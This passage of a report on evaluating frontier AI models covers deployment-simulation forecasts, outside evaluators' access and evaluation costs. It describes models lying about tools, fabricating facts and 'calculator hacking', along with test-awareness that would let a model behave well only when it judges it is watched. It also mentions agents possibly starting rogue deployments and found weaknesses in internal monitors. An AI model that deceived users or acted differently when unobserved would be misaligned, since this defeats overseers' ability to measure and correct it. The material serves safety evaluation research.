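| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common, which would have been useful to know before release.

### How good the forecasts were

Knowing just whether a fault will become more or less common helps with a release decision. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, on cases where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 of 13 (54 percent).

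Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the two methods disagreed on only five of them. The simulation was right in all five, but three concerned extremism, where no model had given a single unsafe answer to the Challenging Prompts. The researchers counted those ties as errors, which is reasonable because a test that always gives zero cannot predict a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the Challenging Prompts in seven. The simulation's advantage is probably real, but it comes partly from the extremism cases.

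The researchers had also registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4 in advance. The most important one failed. It held that the simulation would predict rates better than a baseline that simply reused GPT-5.2's rate for each category. To score a forecast p against K faulty replies out of N, they used

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count more probable. The simulation scored lower than the baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, with no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66).

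The formula gives common faults more influence than rare ones, so a few categories largely decided the outcome. The simulation lost most on fabricated facts and calculator hacking, but gained nearly as much on lying about tools as it lost on fabricated facts. It also failed because many rates hardly changed between the two models, which made a prediction of "no change" hard to beat. The simulation was closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. A developer doesn't know in advance which group a category will fall into, so the first group's result alone doesn't show how accurate the method is.

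Some of the simulation's errors look like a consistent bias, which a developer could try to correct. For GPT-5.2, the simulation produced 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 56.0. Multiplying that real rate by the simulated ratio of GPT-5.4's rate to GPT-5.2's gives a forecast of about 54 for GPT-5.4, much closer to the actual 63.4 than the direct forecast of 36.5. For sexual content, the same correction makes the forecast worse, lowering it from 92.1 to about 81 when the real rate was 110.2.

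The second hypothesis, that the simulation would predict rates better than Challenging Prompts, has some support. The simulation did better in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the timing weakens this result. The researchers registered their original forecasts on 6 March 2026, before OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 to the public, and these did not significantly beat either baseline. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later corrected errors in the baselines, which made the comparisons less favourable to the simulation. They say the final result is not a confirmatory test. It is good evidence that the improved method can work, but the method has not yet been shown to make successful forecasts before a release.

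Their third hypothesis was that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 3 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies. The audit of real conversations found no new kind, which supports the hypothesis if the audit reliably notices any behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for its sensitivity is a single case, in which it detected calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, the model where that behaviour first appeared.

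### The 21-fold error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. OpenAI would have expected the fault to become rarer, but it became about three times as common.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues changed one input at a time, as in the general decomposition of the gap between a test and deployment. They ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had already had with GPT-5.4, so that the messages were right and only the simulated environment could be wrong. Write F for the original forecast, M for the rate in this matched simulation and R for the real rate. Then

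F / R = (M / R) × (F / M)

The ratio M / R gives the error caused by differences in the environment, such as tools that respond differently, and F / M gives the error caused by using conversations with an older model.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the calculator hacking error (21 / 2.5 ≈ 8.4). The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from that behind ChatGPT, and they say they have since fixed this. If they are right, future forecasts should avoid some of the worst errors. A developer can calculate how much of the error comes from the environment only after release, because the calculation requires conversations with the new model. Before release, it can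 check the environment by replaying the current model's conversations and comparing the results with that model's real rates.

### Whether the model notices the simulation

Williams and colleagues also tested whether replayed conversations look like tests. They asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or evaluation. It recognised 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from each type of traditional test, including tests of coding, mathematics and misaligned behaviour. It wrongly flagged 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests. Many of these came from people trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with school assignments. The tests were recognisable mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

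A model that misbehaved only when it judged a conversation to be real, and judged as accurately as in this experiment, would behave well in at least 98.9 percent of the traditional tests, so evaluators would have little chance of catching it. In the simulated deployment, the share of conversations flagged as tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share in real traffic, which puts it at about 14 percent at most. The same model would judge at least 86 percent of the simulated conversations to be real and could misbehave in them, where graders might see it.

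GPT-5.2's written reasoning gave similar results. It included statements that the model was in an alignment test in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of cases across two groups of such tests, but in only 0.018 percent of real conversations. It included reasoning about how someone would oversee or grade the model's work in 62 to 76 percent of the same tests and in 0.12 percent of real conversations. The simulated rates were again within a factor of 2.6 of the real ones. The absence of such statements is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test, so the classification results are more useful, but all the measures agree.

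This comparison used the easiest case, in which GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues an older model's conversation and may notice that the earlier replies are not in its style. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a real conversation accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed. All the judges they tried rated conversations with Claude models as more natural than those with GPT or Gemini models. The effect remained after they regenerated the last reply or the last nine messages. Their result concerns differences between companies' models, and two successive GPT models are probably more alike. But a developer should still measure awareness again with the new model on the old conversations, instead of assuming that real messages will keep it from recognising the test.

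### Simulating the tools

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the model needs only the text so far. Replaying an agent's session is harder because the agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change code or contact other computers. If evaluators connect an untested model to the live systems, the model could cause the damage they want to predict. If they give it no working tools, the situation no longer resembles the original.

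Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent sends a command, this simulator makes up a plausible response. They tried it on a sample of about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's own staff had used Codex, and gave the simulator several aids:

- The record of the original session, so that an identical command can get the identical answer.
- A copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the simulator can actually run commands.
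- A searchable collection of commands and responses from other sessions.
- Access to network services that lets it read but not change anything.

In a test of realism, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulation for the real session 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all of them, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

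The result is impressive, but GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the simulation, so it may have missed its own errors. A stronger model might spot differences that GPT-5.4 misses. The original record also becomes less useful as the new agent's actions diverge from the old one's, and a more capable agent is likely to diverge further. In a long attack on a network, the simulator would have to invent consistent responses from machines that the original session never touched. A cyber range is better suited to such attacks because the responses come from real software.

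### Using public conversations

Few people outside a developer can see its users' private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Its users had agreed to publication in return for free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower rate of a given fault 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This is much too inaccurate to settle a close comparison, but an outsider could use WildChat to find out roughly which faults are common and which are rare.

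An outsider usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders worked without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, but the difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear how much the reasoning helps. It probably matters most for categories such as fabricated facts, where the grader must judge whether the model recognised that its claim was false. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models better than other companies', because it consists of conversations with ChatGPT.

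### What a replay cannot find

Deployment simulation estimates how often ordinary use goes wrong, and even a large sample says little about very rare failures. Suppose that a model fails catastrophically in one conversation in 10 million. The chance of seeing at least one such failure in a simulation of a million conversations is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 10 percent. The simulation would need about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance. If people then had a billion conversations with the model, about 100 would end in the catastrophic failure, although the simulation had most likely found nothing. These figures also assume that the graders recognise the failure when they see it.

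Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting the measured failure rate for the oversampling. Suppose that all failures occur in 1 percent of traffic, such as conversations about computer security, and that the failure rate within that group is one in 100,000. A million conversations from the group would contain about ten failures, and dividing the measured rate by 100 would give the rate for all traffic. But evaluators have to know which kinds of conversation are likely to fail. If the failures occur in conversations about cooking instead, sampling more security conversations won't reveal them.

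Even with better sampling, the method would not test what an attacker could achieve, because attackers don't send a random selection of ordinary messages. A prompt that appears once in 10 million conversations might work every time for someone who has discovered it. The study also left out the API, through which an attacker would probably connect a model to their own scaffold.

The replayed messages also come from people who were talking to an older model. Those who wanted help with a sophisticated attack may have stopped using that model because it was not good enough, and they may return when a better one appears. The replay therefore contains few of the requests that only the new model can fulfil. To find out how much the new model could help attackers, evaluators still have to write those requests themselves and try hard to make the model succeed.

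## What access outside evaluators get

Most ways of making a test more faithful need something that only the developer has, such as the checkpoint that will ship, a helpful-only model or a sample of recent conversations. An outside evaluator can buy access to a closed model on launch day, but by then the developer has already decided to release it. The evaluator also gets the model with every filter on and a customer's usage limits. Testing earlier or more thoroughly requires the developer's cooperation, which is usually voluntary.

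### What each missing item does to the result

| What the evaluator lacks | Likely error |
|---|---|
| The version that will ship | The result describes a different model |
| A helpful-only variant | Refusals count as inability, so the score is too low |
| The model's written reasoning | A refusal, a software fault or deliberate failure looks like a lack of skill |
| The tool formats used in training | Badly formed commands lower the score |
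| Details of the safeguards | Tests miss the weak points, so the protection looks stronger than it is |
| Usage data | Test cases differ from real requests, so estimated failure rates can be too high or too low |
| Time | Evaluators cannot repair faulty tests or build new ones, so they miss capabilities |
| Adequate rate limits | Too few attempts, or attempts that end too early, so rare successes do not appear |

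Evaluators can't be sure that the version they test is the one being sold. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that the version that does best in an audit may not be the one that sells best, which gives a developer a reason to submit one and sell another. They suggest labelling every version with an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. Evaluators could then state which version they tested, and customers could check whether the product has the same label. But both would have to trust the developer to label versions correctly unless someone tied the labels to the weights, for example with a checksum.

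Most of the errors in the table make a system look less capable than it is, but missing information about training data can make it look more capable. Researchers were impressed when GPT-4 drew a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. Bucknall and colleagues note that a public web page collects TikZ drawings of animals, so the model may have been adapting examples it had seen. An evaluator who cannot search the training data has trouble telling whether the model adapted an example or worked out the drawing itself.

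Rate limits can make a single test take up an evaluator's whole access period. Ten attempts at AISI's cyber range, with 100 million tokens each, use a billion tokens. At a limit of 100,000 tokens a minute, those attempts would take 10,000 minutes, or about seven days of continuous running. An evaluator with a week of access would have no time for other tests.

Access to the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token can partly make up for a shortage of attempts. Suppose that a test consists of 100 multiple-choice questions drawn at random from a large pool. On half of them the model has a 10 percent chance of answering correctly, and on the other half 50 percent. Its expected score is 30 percent. An evaluator who asks each question once gets a score with two sources of chance variation: which questions the test happens to contain (a variance of 0.04 per question) and which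 answer the model happens to give (0.17). The standard error is

√((0.04 + 0.17) / 100) ≈ 0.046

or 4.6 percentage points. Asking every question ten times reduces it to 2.4 points. Reading the probability of the right answer directly removes the second source altogether and gives √(0.04 / 100), or 2 points, after asking each question once. The method suits questions with short answers. In an attack on a network that takes millions of tokens, there is no single probability to read.

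### Three levels of access

Evaluators and developers have lacked a common vocabulary for describing access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that separates access to the model, information about it and time to test it.

Charnock and colleagues divide access to the model by depth. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as token probabilities, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access covers all the internal numbers, including gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would change the output. They divide information into training data, the configuration of the deployed system, the developer's own test results, and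 the developer's safeguards. They then combine everything into three levels, each including the previous one.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only variants, written reasoning and the option of turning filters off | Fine-tuning, control over how the model picks tokens, token probabilities, the filters' responses | All internal numbers, custom training objectives, the filters themselves |
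| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, system prompt, tools, brief statements about internal tests, design and performance of the safeguards | Non-public tool configurations, settings used in deployment, detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, scaffold design, full test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
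| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Even Level 1 is far more than a customer gets, because it includes the helpful-only model and the option to turn off the filters. Level 2 would let an evaluator imitate an attacker who can fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide it now, and cite cases where companies have provided parts of it. For instance, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American institutes several versions of their filters, with details of the design and known weaknesses. The examples come from separate projects, so they do not show that any evaluator has had all of Level 2 at once. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed model.

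Deep access in one area does not replace access in another. A full description of the training data will not reveal a hidden backdoor that evaluators could find only by examining the model's internals. An evaluator with five days will get little from a thousand pages of internal test reports. More time can even make an evaluation less faithful, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, because a developer may change the model significantly during the 20 days.

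None of the levels includes usage data, so even an evaluator at Level 3 could not replay recent conversations as OpenAI did in its deployment simulation. None sets a minimum number of tokens. Matching Level 1 to minor updates assumes that the developer already knows which updates are minor, but the evaluator may need to test that. The taxonomy may be most useful for reporting. If every outside evaluation listed its access under these headings, readers could see which errors to expect.

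### The EU Code and AEF-1

Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, outside evaluators should have "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues write that this can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they believe their three levels correspond to these standards. For most risks and test methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as an appropriate amount of time. Where relevant, evaluation teams should also get the system prompt, training data, past results and the document describing how the model should behave.

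Some of the correspondence depends on interpretation. For monitoring after release, the Code calls for access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards, along with their written reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that developers should provide the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are likely to be similar. The inference is sensible, and outsiders who find a danger before release can still affect the release decision. But a company could reply that the Code calls for this access only after release. Charnock and colleagues accept that the Code can be read in different ways, and that following best practice is not always enough to comply.

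AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal results and known vulnerabilities where they matter to the evaluation. The AI Evaluator Forum recommends letting evaluators fine-tune the model whenever users can.

This approach fits the idea of faithfulness better than ranked access levels do. Evaluators need fine-tuning access to support a claim about what a thief could do with the weights, even if the update is small, but they need very little beyond the public product to support a claim about how often it refuses. The drawback is that someone has to decide what access is sufficient. If the developer decides, the standard has little force, whereas a fixed list at least lets outsiders see what is missing.

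### Why developers hold back

Developers worry about competitors as well as criminals. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a leaked training method could be very valuable to a rival. Evaluators who work with several companies might unintentionally pass on what they learn. Deep access can also reveal things the developer never intended to share. For example, researchers have inferred details of a model's architecture from the token probabilities it returns.

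The access most useful for testing dangerous capabilities is also the most useful for misuse. A malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack, and a leaked list of a filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. Giving access also takes staff time, because somebody has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, often in the busiest weeks before a launch.

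Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers had stolen an access key for public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called the incidents near misses and increased its spending on security. A small non-profit that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so developers' concern about leaks is reasonable.

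Charnock and colleagues argue that ordinary precautions can deal with most of this. A developer can offer fine-tuning and some internal measurements through an online interface, so that the weights never leave its servers. It can set up accounts that expire automatically, log what evaluators do, or have them read documents in a supervised room. A single liaison and a standard contract would save staff time. Evaluators can also take precautions. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and restricts knowledge of an unreleased model to the researchers working on it, who refer to it by a codename.

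These precautions can create a new problem, because evaluators have secrets of their own. If a developer sees the test questions, they may end up in the training data of its next model, which would then score well without having gained the ability. Questions about national security can be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall and colleagues express the conflict in terms of sets. Let P_M be the information that the model's owner wants to keep private and R_M the information that it needs from the evaluator, and define P_E and R_E in the same way for the evaluator. There is a mutual privacy problem when

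P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅

so that each side needs something the other wants to hide. Logging shows how this happens. A developer who wants to catch a malicious evaluator needs to read the prompts, but those prompts are the test.

Secure enclaves could help with this. An enclave is a protected part of a processor that can run an agreed program on data neither party can read. The developer loads the model, the evaluator loads the questions, and only the score comes out. A zero-knowledge proof could also let a developer prove that particular weights produced an answer without revealing the weights, which would expose a swapped version. Charnock and colleagues say these tools must become more efficient on large computations and easier to operate before anyone can rely on them at scale.

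Enclaves also suit some tests better than others. An evaluator may need only the score from a multiple-choice quiz, but much of the work in an agent test is reading the record to find out why the model failed. METR judged that most of o1's failures were probably spurious, but an evaluator who saw only the final score would have counted them as real.

### From one week to internal access

In 2025, outside evaluators had far less time than the four weeks the Code describes as appropriate. Apollo Research and AISI each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Apollo raised the concern that the model's low rate of deception might partly reflect its awareness of being tested. Examining this properly takes follow-up experiments, and a few days are hardly enough for those. OpenAI had already drawn complaints about similarly rushed evaluations in April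 2025.

Evaluators with little time or access have sometimes had to rely on statements from the developer. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR couldn't check this, but the assurance was still some evidence, because a false one would embarrass OpenAI if it were discovered.

METR had much more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, which an outsider with only the public products could not have tested. Each also shared the models' raw reasoning and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission,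 but could not make it robust against serious efforts to stop it.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. However, they could redact or anonymise their own information, and METR disclosed only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. Until a company approved the use of its information, it could also leave the pilot without public notice.

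Letting companies withdraw silently can bias the published results, even if every published finding is correct. Suppose 30 percent of companies would get an alarming assessment, and half of those withdrew while all the others stayed. Alarming results would then make up only about 18 percent of those published (0.15 / 0.85). Nothing suggests that a company withdrew for this reason, but readers can't rule it out under the agreement. METR could remove the doubt by publishing the number of companies that begin each round.

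METR has also sent staff into companies to test particular defences. Its *Updates* page lists a three-week exercise at Anthropic, published in March 2026, in which a staff member found several new vulnerabilities in the systems that monitor the company's internal agents. In another three-week exercise, at OpenAI and published in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found several new vulnerabilities. The two exercises are good evidence that this kind of access is useful, because the companies' own teams had every opportunity to find these weaknesses first.

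### Who tests first

Governments can restrict evaluators' access as well as provide it. In early September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026). On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

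A government may have good reasons to look first at a model that could help attack its own networks. How much this hampers other testers depends on the length of the delay. AISI loses a few days if the American testers finish early, but if they finish at launch, it can no longer influence the release and, without a special arrangement, has to test the public product with its safeguards on. The American institute's tests might not replace AISI's, since AISI has spent months building its own cyber ranges. Opus 5.5 did get some outside testing before release, from METR, which published a summary of its evaluation on launch day.

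The interruption does not seem to have lasted. AISI has since tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, and has run OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest range. On 4 December, Anthropic told a committee of British MPs that it looked forward to continuing its work with the institute. These events don't show whether American officials still get to test first.

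### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the first, a team led by Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Embedded evaluators are meant to follow models through training, observe release decisions and talk directly to staff. They should therefore be able to see for themselves which checkpoint ships and whether it matches the one they tested. Anthropic acknowledged there were no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

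In October, Anthropic extended similar access to six people from METR. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to narrow the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives the terms. The METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

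Companies had wanted more control than this. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a report based on two people familiar with the negotiations. According to the report, Anthropic and OpenAI sought strict control over publication until at least 5 October, although both had recently promised to let evaluators work freely. One idea under discussion was to ban reviewers from working at two companies at once. This would reduce the risk of leaks, but it would also prevent evaluators from comparing companies, and there are few experienced evaluators. Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work.

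In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Agreeing the scope in advance helps both sides plan, but it could prevent an assessor from investigating a problem that nobody expected.

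METR's first major publication after the October announcement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a much broader right than the one it had described three weeks earlier. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers advance faster.

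Liam Byrne, who chairs a parliamentary committee in Britain, then wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied and refused to provide the unredacted report. She accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The redactions may well be justified, since publishing methods for speeding up AI development could itself increase the danger. But MPs who want to know how fast Anthropic is moving can't see the evidence and have to trust METR's reading of it.

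### Whether access produces evidence

A company can give outside evaluators full access without the public learning anything about its models. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. An evaluator who has the right model weights and every transcript, and who works alongside the safety team, may still choose a task that has little to do with the threat. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar view from Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter.

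Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control over AI. An auditor checks a defined claim by an accepted method, but AI companies seldom make claims clear enough to verify, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore rests largely on judgement, so Cotra wants the evidence made public to let others judge for themselves. METR's assessment of Anthropic supports her case. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

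The objection is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities. When AISI reports how often a model took over a simulated network, and describes the network, the budget and the safeguards, readers can assess much of the evidence without seeing any trade secrets. AISI still needs access to run such a test with the safeguards off, as evaluators do for much of the best evidence about capabilities. But when an evaluator summarizes its judgement of a company's internal state without publishing the evidence, readers can trust the summary only about as much as they trust the evaluator.

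Developers could measure how much access helps by preparing several models, giving some of them a hidden dangerous ability, and asking evaluators with different levels of access to find it. If teams with black-box access found it in 3 cases out of 10 and teams with fine-tuning access found it in 9, that would show that a black-box search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the ability is absent. The figures would be only a rough guide, because planted abilities might be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

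### Dependence on goodwill

A company can withdraw access that it grants voluntarily, so an evaluator has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR acknowledges in its report on the four companies that the need for good relations affected the design of the pilot, including the option of silent exit, and made it slower to object to redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak claims is often good practice, but only METR can tell whether it would have left out equally weak claims that flattered a company.

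Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. He also rejects Anthropic's comparison with bank supervisors, who have state power behind them.

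His point about authority is correct, but METR's findings are still valuable. Its staff found weaknesses in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and it told the public that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence. An evaluator wholly under the company's control would probably not have published that. It has also become harder for the companies to withdraw access since they promised it in public. However, METR's presence does not guarantee that someone would stop a dangerous release.

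Evaluators can also depend on AI companies financially. METR relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses a significant number of free tokens from them. Long agent runs are currently expensive enough that METR could have to run smaller tests if a company gave it fewer tokens. Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company concerned. Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays for its work. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough not to depend on a single client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI.

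Independent funding would not be enough to secure access. The British government funds AISI, but in September the institute still had to wait for models because it had no right to demand them. A legal right of access would make evaluators much less dependent on companies' goodwill, if the law also specified which versions they could test, how much time they would have and what they could publish. If the law required only "appropriate" access, evaluators would still have to negotiate most of what they need with the company whose models they are testing.

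## The cost and danger of realistic tests

Even an evaluator with full access has to pay for its tests and make sure they don't hurt anyone. Both become harder as the tests become more realistic.

The cost of running an agent test is roughly

cost = tasks × attempts × configurations × versions × price per run

where a configuration is one combination of tools, token budget and safeguards. Suppose an evaluator sets 200 tasks, allows ten attempts at each, tries three configurations and pays $10 a run. It makes 6,000 runs and spends $60,000 before staff time. That covers one version of the model. If the developer sends five checkpoints before launch and the evaluator repeats everything, the cost rises to $300,000.

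The price per run depends mostly on how long the agent works. On AISI's Zero Energy range, the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, 6,000 runs would cost about $1.0 million and $2.6 million. With 100 copies of GPT-6 Astra working at once, the runs would take about 15 weeks. More copies would shorten this if the developer's rate limits allowed them, but one run would still take nearly two days, so an evaluator who found a bug in the test would have to wait at least that long for a corrected result.

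Evaluators respond to long runs by using far fewer tasks. Twelve GPT-6.2 Astra runs on Zero Energy cost only about $2,000, far less than the five months of work that went into the range. But those runs show how the model does on only one network. An evaluator who wanted results from 20 networks of that quality would have to pay to build them.

Evaluators also have to decide how much to spend on each attempt. METR (2026) notes that they can report a model's score at a high level of spending, but that this is not well defined if the score never levels off. They can instead choose a score and report the least spending that reaches it. For a cyber range, this could be the price of a 50 percent chance of taking over the network, which is easy to compare with what a criminal group can afford. This method gives no figure for a model that never reaches the chosen score, so a claim that a model can't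 do something still needs a justified spending limit.

### Published prices

The most detailed public accounts concern ordinary benchmarks, not tests of dangerous capabilities. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices as of April 2026. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project that tests agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or less than $2 a run. Tests that involve longer work cost more:

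| Benchmark | Task | Cost of testing one agent once |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fix 50 software problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | Answer questions using tools | $8 to $2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | Enter 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 |
| PaperBench | Replicate 20 research papers | About $9,500 |

The wide ranges come from differences in the model, the scaffold and the token budget. More expensive runs do not always get better results. On a web browsing test, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 percent.

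Most of these prices cover only one attempt per task. With eight attempts per task, the leaderboard would cost about $320,000 and PaperBench more than $75,000 per agent.

Human comparison groups can cost more than the AI runs. RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks built by METR, needs only $140 to $840 of hardware for one pass by an agent. Human experts made 71 attempts of up to eight hours each, which would cost up to $56,800 at $100 an hour. METR can reuse those results for later models, but an uplift trial has to recruit new people for each generation of models because the participants' success depends on the model they use. For example, if 150 participants each worked 100 hours at $25 an hour, their wages would cost $375,000, not counting the laboratory, materials or supervisors.

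### Who pays, and what gets dropped

Developers pay for their own tests, while outside evaluators depend on governments, donors, paying clients or free tokens from the companies they assess. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that academics, journalists and government institutes now run out of money before they reach the limits of their methods. Cost is also the main obstacle to the quick outside tests that *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* recommends for new releases.

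Repeated attempts are the easiest part of a test to cut, because the report still contains a score for every task. But a single run doesn't show how often a system succeeds every time, or how often it succeeds at least once in several attempts. In one customer-service benchmark, performance fell from 60 percent on a single run to 25 percent when agents had to succeed on all eight runs. The lower figure matters to a company that needs reliable service. A criminal who needs only one success in eight attempts cares about the share of tasks that agents complete at least once, which is at least 60 percent and may be much higher.

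Evaluators can also save money by removing an expensive part of the task. OpenAI made a version of PaperBench in which agents write code but nobody runs it, which cuts the cost by more than half. A cyber test could similarly grade a plan of attack without letting the model carry it out.

Testing on fewer tasks works well for question sets. Researchers have cut the computation for one large collection by a factor of 100 to 200 while keeping nearly the same ranking of models. For agents, the best reported reduction is a factor of 2 to 3.5, achieved by keeping only the tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts solved. This method is sensible for ranking models but risky when testing for dangerous abilities, because it removes the tasks that every earlier model failed, and a new ability is likely to show up first on those.

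Evaluators could avoid paying for the same runs twice by publishing full records, as *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends. They will have to be more selective about what they publish from tests of dangerous capabilities, since the record of a successful attack can show readers how to carry it out.

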